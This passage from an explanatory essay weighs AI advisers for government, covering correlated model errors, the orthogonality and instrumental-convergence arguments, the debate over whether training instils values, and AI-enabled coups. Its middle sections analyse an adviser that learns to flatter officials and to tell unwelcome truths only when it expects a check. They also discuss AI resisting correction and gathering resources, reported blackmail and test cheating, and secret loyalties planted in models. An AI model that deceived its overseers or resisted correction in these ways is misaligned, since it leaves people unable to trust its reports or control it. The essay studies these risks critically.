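independent ones. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested a panel of nine AI judges with an average correlation of 0.39, which makes them worth about 2.2. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items, whereas independent judges would almost never all have failed together. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), which tested rough numerical estimates, 30 answers from different models were worth only 1.65 independent ones.

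Forecasts have the same problem. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) tested models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 questions with known outcomes. Their errors correlated at 0.77 on average, compared with the 0.1 to 0.3 he cites as typical among human forecasters, and all three overestimated how often the answer would be yes. The models date from 2024, so the figure may differ for current ones. But *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models had more similar errors, so better models may not solve the problem.

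Taking a vote among models can even give worse results than asking the best one. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) put legal questions to 15 models. The majority answer was right 84.3% of the time, but the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but the models that were wrong usually chose the same wrong option. A court that had already tested the models on questions with known answers would do better to ask only the best one.

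Consulting a second model from another company mainly helps guard against faults specific to the first, such as a hidden bias towards its maker. It protects much less against mistakes that both models learned from the same text. To preserve its members' independent judgement, a committee could have them write down their views before they see the AI's. It could also ask the AI for evidence and objections before asking for a verdict.

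This may not yet be a serious problem among experts. Spiro looked at 179 questions that were open on the forecasting site Metaculus before and after ChatGPT came out. The human forecasts moved towards the models' answers, but no more than one would expect from people learning the truth. However, the study had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one it estimated. Metaculus forecasters were also much more accurate than the models, so they had little reason to copy them, though a town council might have more.

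### When a bad policy pays

A wasteful policy can survive even when everybody understands it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a tariff costs 50 million households $20 a year each and earns 1,000 producers $600,000 a year each. The households lose $1 billion and the producers gain $600 million, so the country is $400 million worse off. An honest AI could explain this to every household, but few people would campaign over $20, while every producer would pay lobbyists to protect $600,000.

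Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Shulman for 80,000 Hours, raised a more troubling version of this objection. President Trump's opponents stood to gain in 2020 if a vaccine came after the election, and Wiblin asked whether they could have used their own AI advisers to work out how to delay it. He also doubted that greater intelligence would help with social questions that nobody can answer without running experiments.

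On what can be known, Shulman pointed out that people understand disease and the economy much better than they did 200 years ago, and that AI could put vastly more thought into such questions than people ever have. He also thinks that the people who know most about a question often largely agree, but that politicians, and especially voters, can't easily tell who those people are. This answer is reasonable where the evidence exists but is scattered or badly interpreted, and weaker where it doesn't exist, because more thinking can't supply the results of a trial that nobody has run.

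Shulman's main answer to the question of who would listen to good advice is again that it serves leaders' own interests. An opposition gains from sabotage only if voters blame the wrong people. He mentioned the accusation that Republicans in Congress blocked legislation under President Obama and then campaigned on the lack of progress. If voters could ask a trusted AI who caused the delay, the tactic would backfire. They could also tell the damage a hurricane caused from the damage a slow government response caused, and punish leaders only for the second.

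This works best when the harm is large enough to change votes. It would do little about the tariff, because each household already knows whom to blame and has only $20 at stake. The AI delegates and negotiators that Hall and Forethought propose might do more, since they make it easier to act as well as to learn who is to blame. The negotiators could offer the producers $700 million a year to give up the tariff, which would leave the producers $100 million better off and the households $300 million better off. The producers would have AI negotiators too, and might hold out for more. Even this might not help in a dictatorship, because people who know whom to blame still can't vote the dictator out.

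### Recognising better advice

People need advice most where their own judgement is poor, which is also where they are worst at judging the advice. A track record partly solves this problem, because people can see that weather forecasts are usually right without understanding meteorology. Shulman argues that science won public trust in a similar way, by producing discoveries that visibly worked.

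It takes many forecasts to establish an adviser's track record. On 100 yes-or-no questions, an adviser that is right 75% of the time will typically score within about 4 percentage points of 75%, so the test may not distinguish it from one that is right 70% of the time. With 1,000 questions, the typical error falls to about 1.4 points, which is usually enough to tell them apart. An AI could answer 1,000 questions about prices or rainfall in a day and have its score within months. But a country rewrites its constitution perhaps once in a century, and skill at forecasting rainfall may not carry over to constitutional decisions.

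A good record of forecasts is also different from a good record of recommendations. If a government follows an adviser's recommendation to close the schools and few children fall ill, as the adviser predicted, the recommendation may still have been wrong. Nobody sees what would have happened if the schools had stayed open.

A slant that serves the maker's interests is even harder to detect. If 10 of the 1,000 questions were about regulating AI companies, and the maker slanted the adviser to get them all wrong instead of mostly right, its overall score would fall by less than one percentage point, which is too little to notice. Testers would have to examine those questions separately, but there are few of them and the answers may not be known for years. Shulman's remedy is for rivals to build their own systems and compare the answers. This would catch a slant towards one company, but it would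 be less useful against a slant that all AI companies have reason to share, such as playing down the dangers of AI. Agreement between models is also weaker evidence than it looks when their errors are so similar.

In *Wise AI Advisors at the Hinge of History*, Goldhaber worries about this kind of bias and about "truth-washing", in which many groups claim to have a truthful AI and the public can't tell which claims are true. He still thinks trusted advisers could help humanity avoid a catastrophe. If almost everybody had an adviser that reasoned by reliable and shared methods, and an uncontrolled race to build superintelligence was dangerous, the advisers would tell people so. People would also know that others were hearing the same thing, which could make it much easier to agree to stop. He insists that developers must not build in the conclusion, because the advisers would then lose the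 trust that makes them useful. His essay describes how this might happen but gives no evidence that it will. Much depends on auditors and shared tests, which he thinks are possible but which mostly don't exist yet.

Some people may not want honest advice. Shulman observes that many people prefer a newspaper that flatters their side, though nobody buys one that promises to lie. He expects some to tell an AI that their religion or politics is certainly correct and ask it to help them stay loyal. Such an AI would reason strangely about anything sacred while still reasoning normally about plumbing and computer code. A government could go further and train AI to make officials score as high as possible on a loyalty index. Its future leaders might then really believe the propaganda, which would make their decisions worse even by the regime's own standards.

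Shulman suggests a way to catch subtler dishonesty. An article can mislead without containing a false sentence, for instance by reporting every crime that members of one group commit. Testers could measure whether reading it leaves people with more false beliefs about questions with known answers, such as official crime figures. A trusted AI could run this test on thousands of articles, or on another AI's advice. The test would help people who want to know whether their adviser is misleading them, but perhaps not those who chose an adviser because it flatters them.

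### Knowing better and having the right to decide

In his 2008 book *Democratic Authority*, the philosopher David Estlund accepts that some people know better than others what a government should do, but denies that this gives them a right to rule. He calls the assumption that it does the "expert/boss fallacy". A dietitian may know what you should eat, but that doesn't entitle her to control your diet. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Estlund rejects epistocracy, or rule by a competent few, because nobody can identify the competent beyond reasonable doubt, so the people left out could rightly object to being ruled by the rest.

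Defenders of epistocracy reply that bad decisions also wrong the people who live with them. The philosopher Jason Brennan compares voters to a jury and argues that a defendant has a right not to be convicted by jurors who ignored the evidence. The limits of the jury theorem give this side some support, because adding members who are much less competent than the existing ones can make the majority less accurate. If an expert who is right 80% of the time shares a decision with two people who are each right 55% of the time, and all three err independently, the majority is right only about 70% of the time. Matching the expert's accuracy would take around 70 independent voters who are each right 55% of the time.

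AI challenges Estlund's argument because an AI's competence is easier to establish than a person's. Testers can give an AI thousands of questions and repeat the exam, whereas a university degree is weak evidence of how well somebody votes. If his objection rested only on doubt about who is competent, a good enough test record might answer it, at least for factual questions. But testers have no answer key for value judgments, such as how much electricity justifies flooding a village. Even a perfect record wouldn't give an AI the right to make people's decisions for them, just as it wouldn't give a dietitian the right to control what clients eat.

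Shulman and most of the proposals for better institutions would keep AI as an adviser and leave the decisions to people. That removes most of the objection, but Shulman's scheme works by making it politically dangerous for a minister to ignore the AI's public advice. If the danger became great enough, no minister would ever refuse the advice, and the AI would in effect be deciding, even though ministers still had the legal power to decide.

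In *Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita (30 ottobre 2026)*, an address to AI scientists and other experts at the Vatican, Pope Leo XIV (2026) called machines tools, not persons, and warned that giving them rights or legal personhood could obscure human responsibility for decisions. People who suffered harm would then face what Catholic Culture's *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development* translates as "a faceless entity". He said that decisions about human life, freedom and the use of force must always remain under effective, informed and responsible human oversight. He also thought that many of the right ethical principles are already known, but that the world lacks institutions, especially international ones, able to put them into practice. If so, strong institutions may be needed before AI can help repair weak ones.

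Leo and Shulman disagree more about blame than about machines. Shulman wants officials to be able to cite the AI's advice, because fear of blame makes them too cautious. But if a minister can say that she only followed the best available advice, a family harmed by her decision may find that nobody is responsible. Holding her fully responsible for the result would make officials too cautious again. A possible compromise is to judge officials on whether a decision was reasonable given what they could have known, not on how it turned out. The minister would still have to explain in public why she accepted the advice, and the state could compensate the family even if she had done nothing wrong.

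### Whether reflection can be hurried

Even if people willingly follow an AI on facts, they may not be able to let it decide what they value. In 2018 the philosopher Will MacAskill described a "long reflection", in which humanity would work out its values before deciding what to do with the future. He suggested it might take 10 billion people 10,000 years. Some researchers now think AI could shorten it to months or weeks. Stefan Torges, in Forethought's *How long is the long reflection?* (2026), argues that this view confuses two processes, which he calls learning and becoming.

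Learning means reaching more accurate beliefs, and Torges agrees that AI could speed it up enormously. He expects people to defer to AI on most factual matters quite soon, because the systems will keep being right and people who listen to them will do better. Becoming means changing what you value and how you decide. He thinks AI can help with this as a mentor or a friend, but can't supply the answer.

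His argument starts with a man who wants revenge. An AI simulates him thousands of times and reports that he would give up the desire if he became a more whole person. Even if the report is accurate, he still wants revenge, because he has not been through whatever would have changed him. It is also unclear which simulation should count. A version of him that had meditated for ten years might disagree with one that had studied philosophy, and he would still have to choose which to trust.

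Predicting his choice doesn't help either, because he hears the prediction before he chooses. Torges considers three cases:

- Only one prediction would still come true after the man heard it. Then either he would have done the same thing anyway, or the prediction itself pushed him into it.
- No prediction would come true, perhaps because he defies whatever he hears. Then the AI has nothing true to tell him.
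- Several predictions would each come true if he heard them. Then the AI makes his choice for him when it picks which one to reveal.

This is a serious problem for Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition, in which a machine does the reflecting for people. Torges expects that after thousands of years of reflection, our wiser selves would seem alien to us. If AI did that reflecting in a few months, people would still have their old values but would have to live in a world built for values they didn't share.

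The argument depends in part on the view that values are at least partly chosen, not discovered. If there are moral facts, AI could help people learn them faster, though Torges notes that people would still have to care enough to act on them. His argument shows that people have to do the becoming themselves, but he is less convincing when he says that it happens on the timescale of a human life. Some people stop eating meat after one visit to a slaughterhouse, and good conversations with an AI might speed up other changes without replacing them.

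It also matters much less for ordinary government than for permanent choices about humanity's future. A city can build flood defences based on the values its residents already have, and change its plans if those values change. A government that postponed every decision until its citizens had finished reflecting would leave them without flood defences.

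## The argument from misaligned goals

Bostrom and Yudkowsky have argued for many years that intelligence doesn't guarantee that an AI will recognise that harming people is wrong, or that a pointless goal isn't worth having. An AI advising a city on flood defences might predict exactly which wall will fail and recommend it anyway, if its goal isn't to prevent floods. Many people find such behaviour hard to believe because they expect a really intelligent machine to have better goals.

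### The argument step by step

Steps 2 and 5 are theses about goals that Bostrom (2012) defended in *The Superintelligent Will*. A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake, not as a means to something else.

1. Intelligence is skill at predicting, planning and finding means to ends.
2. More or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. This is the orthogonality thesis.
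3. So an AI's great intelligence does not show that its goals are good.
4. Training may give an AI goals that differ from the intended ones, and its developers may not notice.
5. Some intermediate goals, such as staying in operation and gaining resources, help with a very wide range of final goals. This is the instrumental convergence thesis.
6. So an AI with the wrong goals would often have reasons to resist correction and to take things that people need.
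7. An AI far more capable than people could succeed at both, and so do enormous harm without any ill will.

The orthogonality thesis supports only step 3. The instrumental convergence thesis supports step 6, where a wrong goal becomes dangerous and not just disappointing. Neither supports step 4, which is a claim about what training does in practice. Most of the current dispute is about that step.

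Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who lead the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, illustrate the orthogonality thesis with tiny titanium cubes in *Orthogonality*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Someone who had to sell such cubes to feed a family would work out how to make them efficiently, even if they found the cubes boring. A mind with no family to feed could have the same planning ability and simply do whatever produces the most cubes. It could get top marks in an ethics exam by calculating which action is most moral, but the answer would not influence what it did. The economist Bryan Caplan (2016), who was arguing against Yudkowsky at the time, still accepted that AIs are not "automatically nice".

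In his account of instrumental convergence, Bostrom lists five intermediate goals: surviving, keeping one's present final goals, thinking better, having better technology and acquiring resources. He compares them to filing a tax return. Nobody has a natural drive to file one, but people with very different ambitions do it because the trouble from not filing would interfere with those ambitions. Even a modest goal can lead to unlimited demand for resources. For example, an AI told to make 32 paperclips could keep using resources to recheck the count.

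Bostrom states this as a tendency with exceptions. An agent might change its own goals so that others will trust it to keep a bargain, and he admits that powerful rivals complicate the reasoning in ways that nobody fully understands. The thesis therefore applies best to a single superintelligence that faces no opposition, and less well to a system that drafts memos in a ministry, among auditors and competing systems.

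### An adviser that learns to please

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a government trains an AI adviser on officials' ratings. The adviser always knows the true answer. On 70% of questions the truth is welcome, and on 30% it is not. Officials approve of 90% of welcome answers and 50% of unwelcome ones. They check one answer in five, and never approve of one that they find to be false. An honest adviser earns an average approval of

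0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.78.

An adviser that always tells officials what they want to hear does better, because they catch it only sometimes. One that can predict when they will check does best.

| What the adviser does | Average approval | True answers | True answers among those checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always tells the truth | 78% | 100% | 100% |
| Always gives the welcome answer | 85% | 70% | 70% |
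| Gives an unwelcome truth only when it expects a check | 88% | 76% | 100% |

Training that rewards approval will favour the adviser in the last row, which foresees checks and so has as good a record on checked answers as the honest adviser. Foreseeing checks takes more skill than plain flattery, so the problem gets worse as the AI improves. If officials checked half of the answers, honesty would narrowly beat plain flattery, but the adviser that foresees checks would still do best, with 84%.

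Officials could fix this particular scheme. If the adviser cannot tell which answers they will check, and it loses slightly more from a caught lie than it gains from one approval, it does better by being honest even when they check only one answer in five. But that works only for questions whose answers somebody can look up. If nobody knows whether a reform caused a boom, nobody can catch the adviser lying about it.

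All of this could happen even if the adviser had only learned a habit of soothing officials and did not want approval. But if it did acquire approval as a final goal, instrumental convergence would give it a reason to prevent stricter grading and to influence who does the grading. Yudkowsky (2004) describes an extreme case in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, in which an AI built around a "reward button" that registers when it pleases users ends up filling the solar system with ever larger records of its own reward.

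People who dismiss the solar-system version often accept the ministry version. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025), Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, the founders of the AI company Mechanize, argue at length against Yudkowsky and Soares. But they count AI systems flattering users and gaming rewards among the most plausible future risks, because existing systems already do both.

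### Whether this adviser is wise

The adviser that lies only when it is safe has several of the skills that psychologists count as wisdom. It sees the question from the official's point of view, adapts to the situation and knows the limits of what it can get away with. This adviser may be very wise if wisdom is only skill at hard problems, but if wisdom also includes concern for others, it isn't wise at all, however skilled it becomes. The question is whether training produces wisdom that includes this concern. Bostrom warns against assuming that a superintelligence would have any of the values that people associate with wisdom, such as benevolence, humility and indifference to possessions.

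Johnson and colleagues are more hopeful. They expect better metacognition to make AI safer, partly by reducing the risk of misaligned goals. This is plausible when the AI is already trying to do what people want, because if it knows that it may have misunderstood its instructions, it will ask before doing something that would flood the village. But an AI can recognize the limits of its knowledge and still never question its goals. The maker of titanium cubes might consult an expert because it knows little about metallurgy, but it wouldn't ask whether the cubes are worth making unless it already cared about something else.

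Self-interest is not a safe substitute for concern either. In *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, another supplement to the book, Yudkowsky and Soares reject the hope that any clever AI will come to value fairness because cheats lose trading partners. Bostrom had already pointed out that an agent that cooperates only because it benefits will stop when it can benefit more from something else.

### Whether better reasoners find better goals

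A more ambitious reply is that there are moral truths, and that a mind better at reasoning than any philosopher would discover them. It would then see that suffering matters and paperclips don't, and would change its goals to match.

Bostrom tests the idea on a character invented by the philosopher Derek Parfit. This man cares about his future pleasures and pains in the normal way, except for those that will fall on a Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight ache on Wednesday. Parfit thought this irrational, and perhaps a fully rational person would grow out of it. But the man could still plan superbly, scheduling all his operations for Tuesdays. Bostrom argues that an AI might likewise plan brilliantly but lack whatever it takes to grasp moral truths, or to be moved by them.

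So the reply works only if moral truths exist, the AI finds them, and finding them changes what the AI does. Human experience gives reason to doubt the last condition. *Response to nostalgebraist* cites high-functioning sociopaths and Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, who by all accounts was very smart and used his intelligence to commit one of the great frauds of the era. These examples don't prove that intelligence has no tendency to improve people's morals, but they do show that nobody should rely on it to do so.

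There is also reason to expect an AI's knowledge to improve more reliably than its values. If an AI has a false belief about physics, its predictions will fail, and training can correct the belief. But an AI can predict eclipses and elections just as well without caring about human welfare, so training it to predict accurately wouldn't necessarily make it care.

Even if the reply is right and the AI finds the moral truth, people might not like it. If evolution shaped human moral beliefs because they helped our ancestors reproduce, those beliefs may be a poor guide to what is right. Dale and Saad argue in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment* that this makes it hard even to say what the alignment problem is. An AI that followed the true morality could behave very differently from one that did what people want, and most people who hope for better government presumably have the second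 kind in mind.

### Whether models absorb human values from human writing

A reply that fits current AI better starts from how developers make it. Language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, in which people often explain what they care about. Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope argued in the 2023 essay *AI is easy to control* that values must be fairly simple, since children learn them within a few years. They added that language models could already make moral judgments about complicated actions, and that an AI that learned morality early would want to stay moral as it grew more powerful. They put the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1%.

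Yudkowsky and Soares expect training to go wrong partly because, in a sense, evolution did. It selected people for passing on their genes, but they like ice cream and use contraception. Pope replies, according to a summary of his *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, that ancestral humans had no concept of genetic fitness, so evolution could not make them want it, whereas models are exposed to human values directly during training. Barnett and colleagues add that evolution could adjust only the genome, which holds very little of what a brain learns, while developers adjust every connection in a network. They think training an AI is more like bringing up a child, and a child raised where everyone condemns lending at interest will very probably condemn it too.

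Belrose and Pope also attack the counting argument. *Counting arguments in AI safety* gives an example: a superintelligence could have any of a vast range of goals, very few of which are compatible with human survival, so we should expect a bad one unless we have a strong reason to think that training selects those few. In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, on their AI Optimists blog, Belrose and Pope apply the same reasoning to a network that learns addition from 992 of the 100 million possible problems with numbers of up to four digits. Almost all of the functions that fit those 992 examples give wrong answers nearly everywhere else, so the counting argument implies that the network should fail on new problems. In practice, such networks learn to add. This is a good answer to anyone who infers that an AI's goals will be bad just because bad goals are more numerous.

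It is less reassuring about the adviser. The network learned to add because all 992 answers in its training data were correct. The adviser is trained on officials' ratings, so if it learned the pattern in its data perfectly, it would be a perfect flatterer. Human writing may have taught it what honesty is, but *Some quick thoughts on "AI is easy to control"* objects that knowing what people want is different from caring about it. If an AI scores just as well by playing along, training does not favor caring over pretending to care.

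Belrose and Pope would reply that this argument assumes a true goal hidden behind the behaviour, and they doubt that there is one. In their view, an AI learns many habits that different situations trigger, and a "goal" is just people's shorthand for the pattern. Their example is a hospital system in which a language model suggests plans for an operation and a second program picks the one least likely to lead to a malpractice suit. They don't expect this system to blackmail the hospital's managers, however many plans it considers. They think it is more likely to pick a silly plan, such as having staff clean the operating theatre for ever and never operate. That failure could still harm the patient, even though it doesn't suggest a machine takeover.

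The case also depends on what kind of AI comes next. In *Thoughts on "AI is easy to control" by Pope & Belrose*, Steven Byrnes finds many of Pope and Belrose's optimistic points plausible for systems trained like today's language models, and many pessimistic points plausible too. But he expects the most powerful systems to work more like brains, which keep learning as they think. Researchers would learn less from an experiment on such a system, because it would already have changed by the time they had the results.

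### Whether human rulers are any better

The alternative to an AI with imperfect goals is usually a person with imperfect goals. Ministers also tell people what they want to hear, and dictators resist correction and gather resources. Yudkowsky and Soares cite misbehaviour such as blackmail, cheating on coding tasks, flattery, and the chatbot Grok calling itself "MechaHitler" as evidence that AIs have alien motives. Barnett and colleagues consider all of it distinctly human. They add that Yudkowsky and Soares seem to favour making people more intelligent, and argue that anyone who would accept superintelligent humans should accept AIs that are morally similar to humans.

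The comparison is fair for ordinary jobs. Governments limit a tax inspector's powers and have somebody audit the files, rather than demanding perfect motives. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith similarly proposes making AI safe by controlling its options as well as its motivations. An AI adviser that can only write reports may not need human values to be useful, provided somebody checks the reports.

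The comparison with humans is much less comforting for a superintelligence, because few people would want any human to have that much power either. Bad rulers need soldiers and tax collectors to obey them, and they eventually die. An AI with ordinary human vices but neither of those limits could be worse than any of these rulers. An AI could be dangerous without being alien, so this reply removes one of Yudkowsky and Soares's premises but leaves much of their worry in place.

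### One attempt or many

Their conclusion, as quoted in *IABIED Book Review*, is that if anyone builds an artificial superintelligence with anything like current techniques and understanding, everyone on Earth will die. Soares told the podcast Clearer Thinking that this would happen as a side effect, because an AI that did not care about people would use the world's resources for its own ends. They also argue in the book that engineers will get only one try. Engineers can test and correct an AI before it is strong enough to kill everyone, but after that their methods must already work, because a superintelligence that tried to kill everyone would succeed.

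Barnett and colleagues see no reason to expect such a sharp line. They note that Microsoft is too powerful for anyone to switch off easily but not nearly powerful enough to take over the world, and they expect AIs to pass through a similar stage. OpenAI's models became far more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 because the company released them, saw problems and fixed them. According to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, fewer people now think developers have to get alignment right the first time. It quotes the researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who thinks developers can survive many failures and learn from them, because no new model will suddenly gain a decisive advantage.

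Repeated attempts help only with failures that somebody notices. Developers who kept retraining the flattering adviser on the same ratings, with the same predictable checks, would make it better at hiding its lies. So the number of attempts matters less than whether the tests improve as fast as the AI does.

Barnett and colleagues have a stronger point about confidence. Yudkowsky and Soares reply to evidence of friendly behaviour by noting that an AI with bad goals could act friendly too. In theory, a colleague who brings in homemade cookies could also be a poisoner. The parallel isn't exact, because people have much more experience of colleagues than of AIs, but millions of uneventful conversations a day should count as some evidence of good goals. The two theses show only that a disaster is possible. Yudkowsky and Soares rely mostly on analogies to argue that it is nearly certain.

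### Whether AI will be any good at philosophy

In his 2019 post *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty*, the computer engineer Wei Dai argued that even if developers gave AI the genuine goal of helping people, it would still have to deal with unsolved philosophical problems, such as what people's real interests are. An AI that advises on pensions, for example, has to weigh the interests of people not yet born against those of people already retired. If it gets the philosophy wrong, it can do harm even though its goal is to help.

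People could try to solve these problems first, but philosophers have worked on some of them for over two thousand years. They could try to understand philosophical reasoning well enough to program it, as they have done with mathematical proof, but nobody knows how. The AI could learn to do philosophy from people, or ask them, but it would then be limited by how well people do it.

Dai's concern fits the way AI has developed. Software could check the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge found with Claude, but no software can check a philosophical argument. If trainers reward such arguments for seeming convincing, they again produce an adviser that learns to please. AI might therefore become superhuman at engineering and persuasion but remain mediocre at philosophy, which would give people more power without much more understanding of what to do with it.

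This isn't inevitable. An AI that is good at finding hidden assumptions and contradictions would help philosophers even if it couldn't settle any questions itself, and Belrose and Pope could say that models have been trained on more moral philosophy than anyone alive has read. But Dai's point weakens the hope that AI will converge on moral truth, since only an AI that is good at philosophy could do so. It also means that wisdom in the fuller sense is harder to train, because an AI adviser could care about others and still not know how to weigh the interests of future generations against those of retired people.

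### Aiming AI at what people would want

Yudkowsky tried to avoid answering such questions in advance by proposing coherent extrapolated volition. His 2004 essay introduces the idea with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. Handing him box A would follow his request without giving him what he wants, so a helpful person would go by what he would have chosen if he had known the facts.

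Yudkowsky proposed that a superintelligence do this for all of humanity. It would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had developed further together. It would act only where these extrapolated wishes agree. Agreement is not a simple majority vote, so a strong and consistent wish of 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak and confused one of 60%. Three things reduce the AI's confidence:

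- *Spread* is unpredictability, as when Fred could turn out to want either of two things.
- *Muddle* is self-contradiction, as when he would complain whether or not he got a banana.
- *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the Fred of today.

The AI would also need much stronger grounds for acting than for refraining. For example, if people's distant future selves might love cheesecake for reasons nobody now understands, the AI would have a reason not to destroy existing cheesecakes, but not a reason to fill the world with them.

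One attraction of the plan is that it avoids permanently fixing the morals of 2004 or of the programmers. It also gives rival groups less to fight over, because programmers from any of them could accept it without first agreeing on religion or politics. Yudkowsky meant it only as a starting point. The system would replace itself or shut down if people's extrapolated wishes favoured a different arrangement or no such AI at all.

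Working out what people would want if they knew more is difficult because learning changes what they want, as well as helping them get it, as it helped Fred. *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* contrasts a hunter-gatherer who wants to become chief with a computer scientist who wants to settle a question about randomly generated patterns. The result may therefore depend on what the AI simulates people learning, and in what order. The extrapolated wishes of billions of people might also never converge on anything important. Yudkowsky wanted the system to fail visibly and safely in that case, but people would still have no goal to give the AI.

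Somebody must also decide whose wishes count. Yudkowsky started with all living humans and asked what to do about infants, because extrapolating only an infant's own wishes might not produce anything like a human adult. He admitted that the programmers' choice of a starting point could permanently affect the outcome.

Checking the result may be even harder. Eliezer Yudkowsky considered appointing a "Last Judge", who would look at the future the AI had planned and answer only yes or no. But an American from 1800 who saw the year 2000 would have been horrified by much of it, including some of the best changes, such as marriages between black and white people. A judge today could likewise reject a good future, or could approve a horrifying one after hearing a clever justification.

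Defining a goal perfectly would not make an AI pursue it. Yudkowsky wrote that choosing a goal was easier than building a system that would keep any chosen goal without wiping out humanity. The proposal therefore assumes that somebody has already dealt with the training problem in step 4 of the argument.

He also warned against using the idea in ordinary life. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, that settles the matter, and nobody should believe a politician who claims to be following Fred's deeper wishes while Fred protests.

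## The argument from concentrated control

A politician who wanted to overrule Fred for his own good would need people to draft the order and enforce it, and any of them might refuse. An AI that faithfully did what its controllers wanted could do much of this work instead, so solving alignment would make it matter more who controls it. Concentration of control means that a small group gains lasting power over others through its command of AI. This could happen quickly, if somebody uses AI to seize power. It could also happen slowly, if AI takes over the work that gives ordinary people their influence, and that could even end with no human in control.

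### Who controls the strongest AI

In *Could a company overpower nations?*, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra (2026) wrote in June that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had been within a few months of each other in capabilities. She warns that the leading company could still gain unprecedented power, particularly if an intelligence explosion begins. If AI made research ten times faster, a three-month lead would equal two and a half years of progress at the old pace.

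The hardware is concentrated too. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. It estimates that Chinese companies together owned just over 5%. But OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all of their computing power from cloud companies, which gives those companies some ability to stop a developer that tried to seize power, if they noticed the attempt and were not involved in it. OpenAI used about 10% to 15% of the world total, and Epoch AI thinks that the best-resourced developers together probably used less than half.

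Nobody knows whether this will last. Maximilian Gahntz argues in *Who Wins AI?* (2026) that it depends on whether models become interchangeable and how much capital it takes to build them. If they are interchangeable and cheap to build, many companies could sell them, like medicines whose patents have expired. If they are interchangeable but expensive, AI would resemble crude oil: customers can buy it from any producer, but only huge companies can drill for it. If models are cheap but specialised, different companies would lead in different niches. If they are expensive and rivals cannot match them, AI would be left to the biggest technology companies.

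Setbacks for the AI industry could also help its largest companies. In *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger*, Tom Wheeler (2026) warns that dominant companies could absorb their rivals after a crash unless regulators act first. In *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger*, Allyn (2026) reports a similar concern from critics of a slowdown, who say that if the leading companies agreed to slow down, they might consolidate their power just as others were trying to catch up. A pause that reduced the risk from misaligned goals could therefore also leave AI in fewer hands.

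TechRadar's *'The right approach is for people to deeply control the future'* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said he too worries about a few powerful players controlling AI. People who distrust AI companies would count OpenAI among those players. Governments are not clearly in charge either. Free Press Journal's *AI Power Concentrated In Private Firms Poses Strategic Challenge For Western Governments* describes a warning that Western governments increasingly depend on private AI companies for security.

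### Whether the aim itself centralises power

*How AI Fails Us* (Siddarth, Acemoglu and colleagues, 2021) blames this concentration on the aim of building AI that works independently of people and outperforms them. If developers measure success by what a machine can do without people, they get the most impressive result by putting as many resources as possible into the machine and involving as few people as possible. A small group of engineers then decides how to use an enormous amount of money.

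Their main example is the $1 billion that Microsoft invested through OpenAI in a single year to develop GPT-3, an early language model. OpenAI had about 150 employees, so the investment was roughly $6.7 million per employee. They calculate that Gosplan, the Soviet planning agency, had about the same ratio of investment to staff in 1975. The comparison is limited because Gosplan, unlike OpenAI, planned a whole economy and had no competitors.

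Siddarth and colleagues would rather fund technology that helps people work together, as Wikipedia and Taiwan's digital democracy project do. They cite economic history in support. In the United States between 1947 and 1987, new technology created tasks for workers about as fast as it took them away. After that, it took tasks away faster than it created them, and workers' share of income fell. Co-author Daron Acemoglu, an economist who has since won a Nobel prize, still holds this view. He told Fortune (2026) that steering AI towards complementing people had been his "bugbear for almost two decades".

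The argument explains why few people build the strongest models better than it explains why few people must control their use. A town council, for example, could run a highly autonomous system under its own instructions. Control can also become concentrated when technology helps people cooperate. Siddarth and colleagues count search engines and social networks among the successes of the tradition they prefer, but a few companies dominate both. They also call autonomous AI an unproductive goal. That claim is less convincing now that Alpöge has found a computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis with Claude, although they could fairly call a mathematician working with a model a collaboration.

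### Seizing power without an army

Even dictators need soldiers to fight, officials to carry out orders and workers to keep the economy going. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought argue that advanced AI could remove this need, and with it one of the oldest protections against tyranny.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a coup needs 500 people and that each of them has a 1% chance of warning the authorities. If they decide independently, the chance that nobody does is

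0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.7%.

If AI does most of the work and the plot needs only ten people, the chance rises to about 90%. Real soldiers tend to join the side they expect to win rather than decide independently, which is partly why large coups sometimes succeed. But a small group has less to hide and fewer people to persuade.

Davidson and colleagues describe three ways plotters could get AI that would help them seize power. A head of state could openly replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey him personally. A company executive could build a secret loyalty into a model that the government then buys for its army. If that model helped to develop later ones, it might pass the loyalty on to them. Or a few people could keep the most capable AI to themselves and set millions of copies to work on strategy, hacking and weapons that nobody else could match.

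In his interview with 80,000 Hours, Shulman explains why democracies do not have coups more often. Each side follows the rules because it expects to do better that way. The losers of an election believe the winners will not mistreat them and that they may win the next one. Countries also keep the army out of politics, so a president who wants to ignore an election result cannot count on its help. AI weakens both protections, because it can replace the people who would have refused to help and give one side an advantage it never has to give up.

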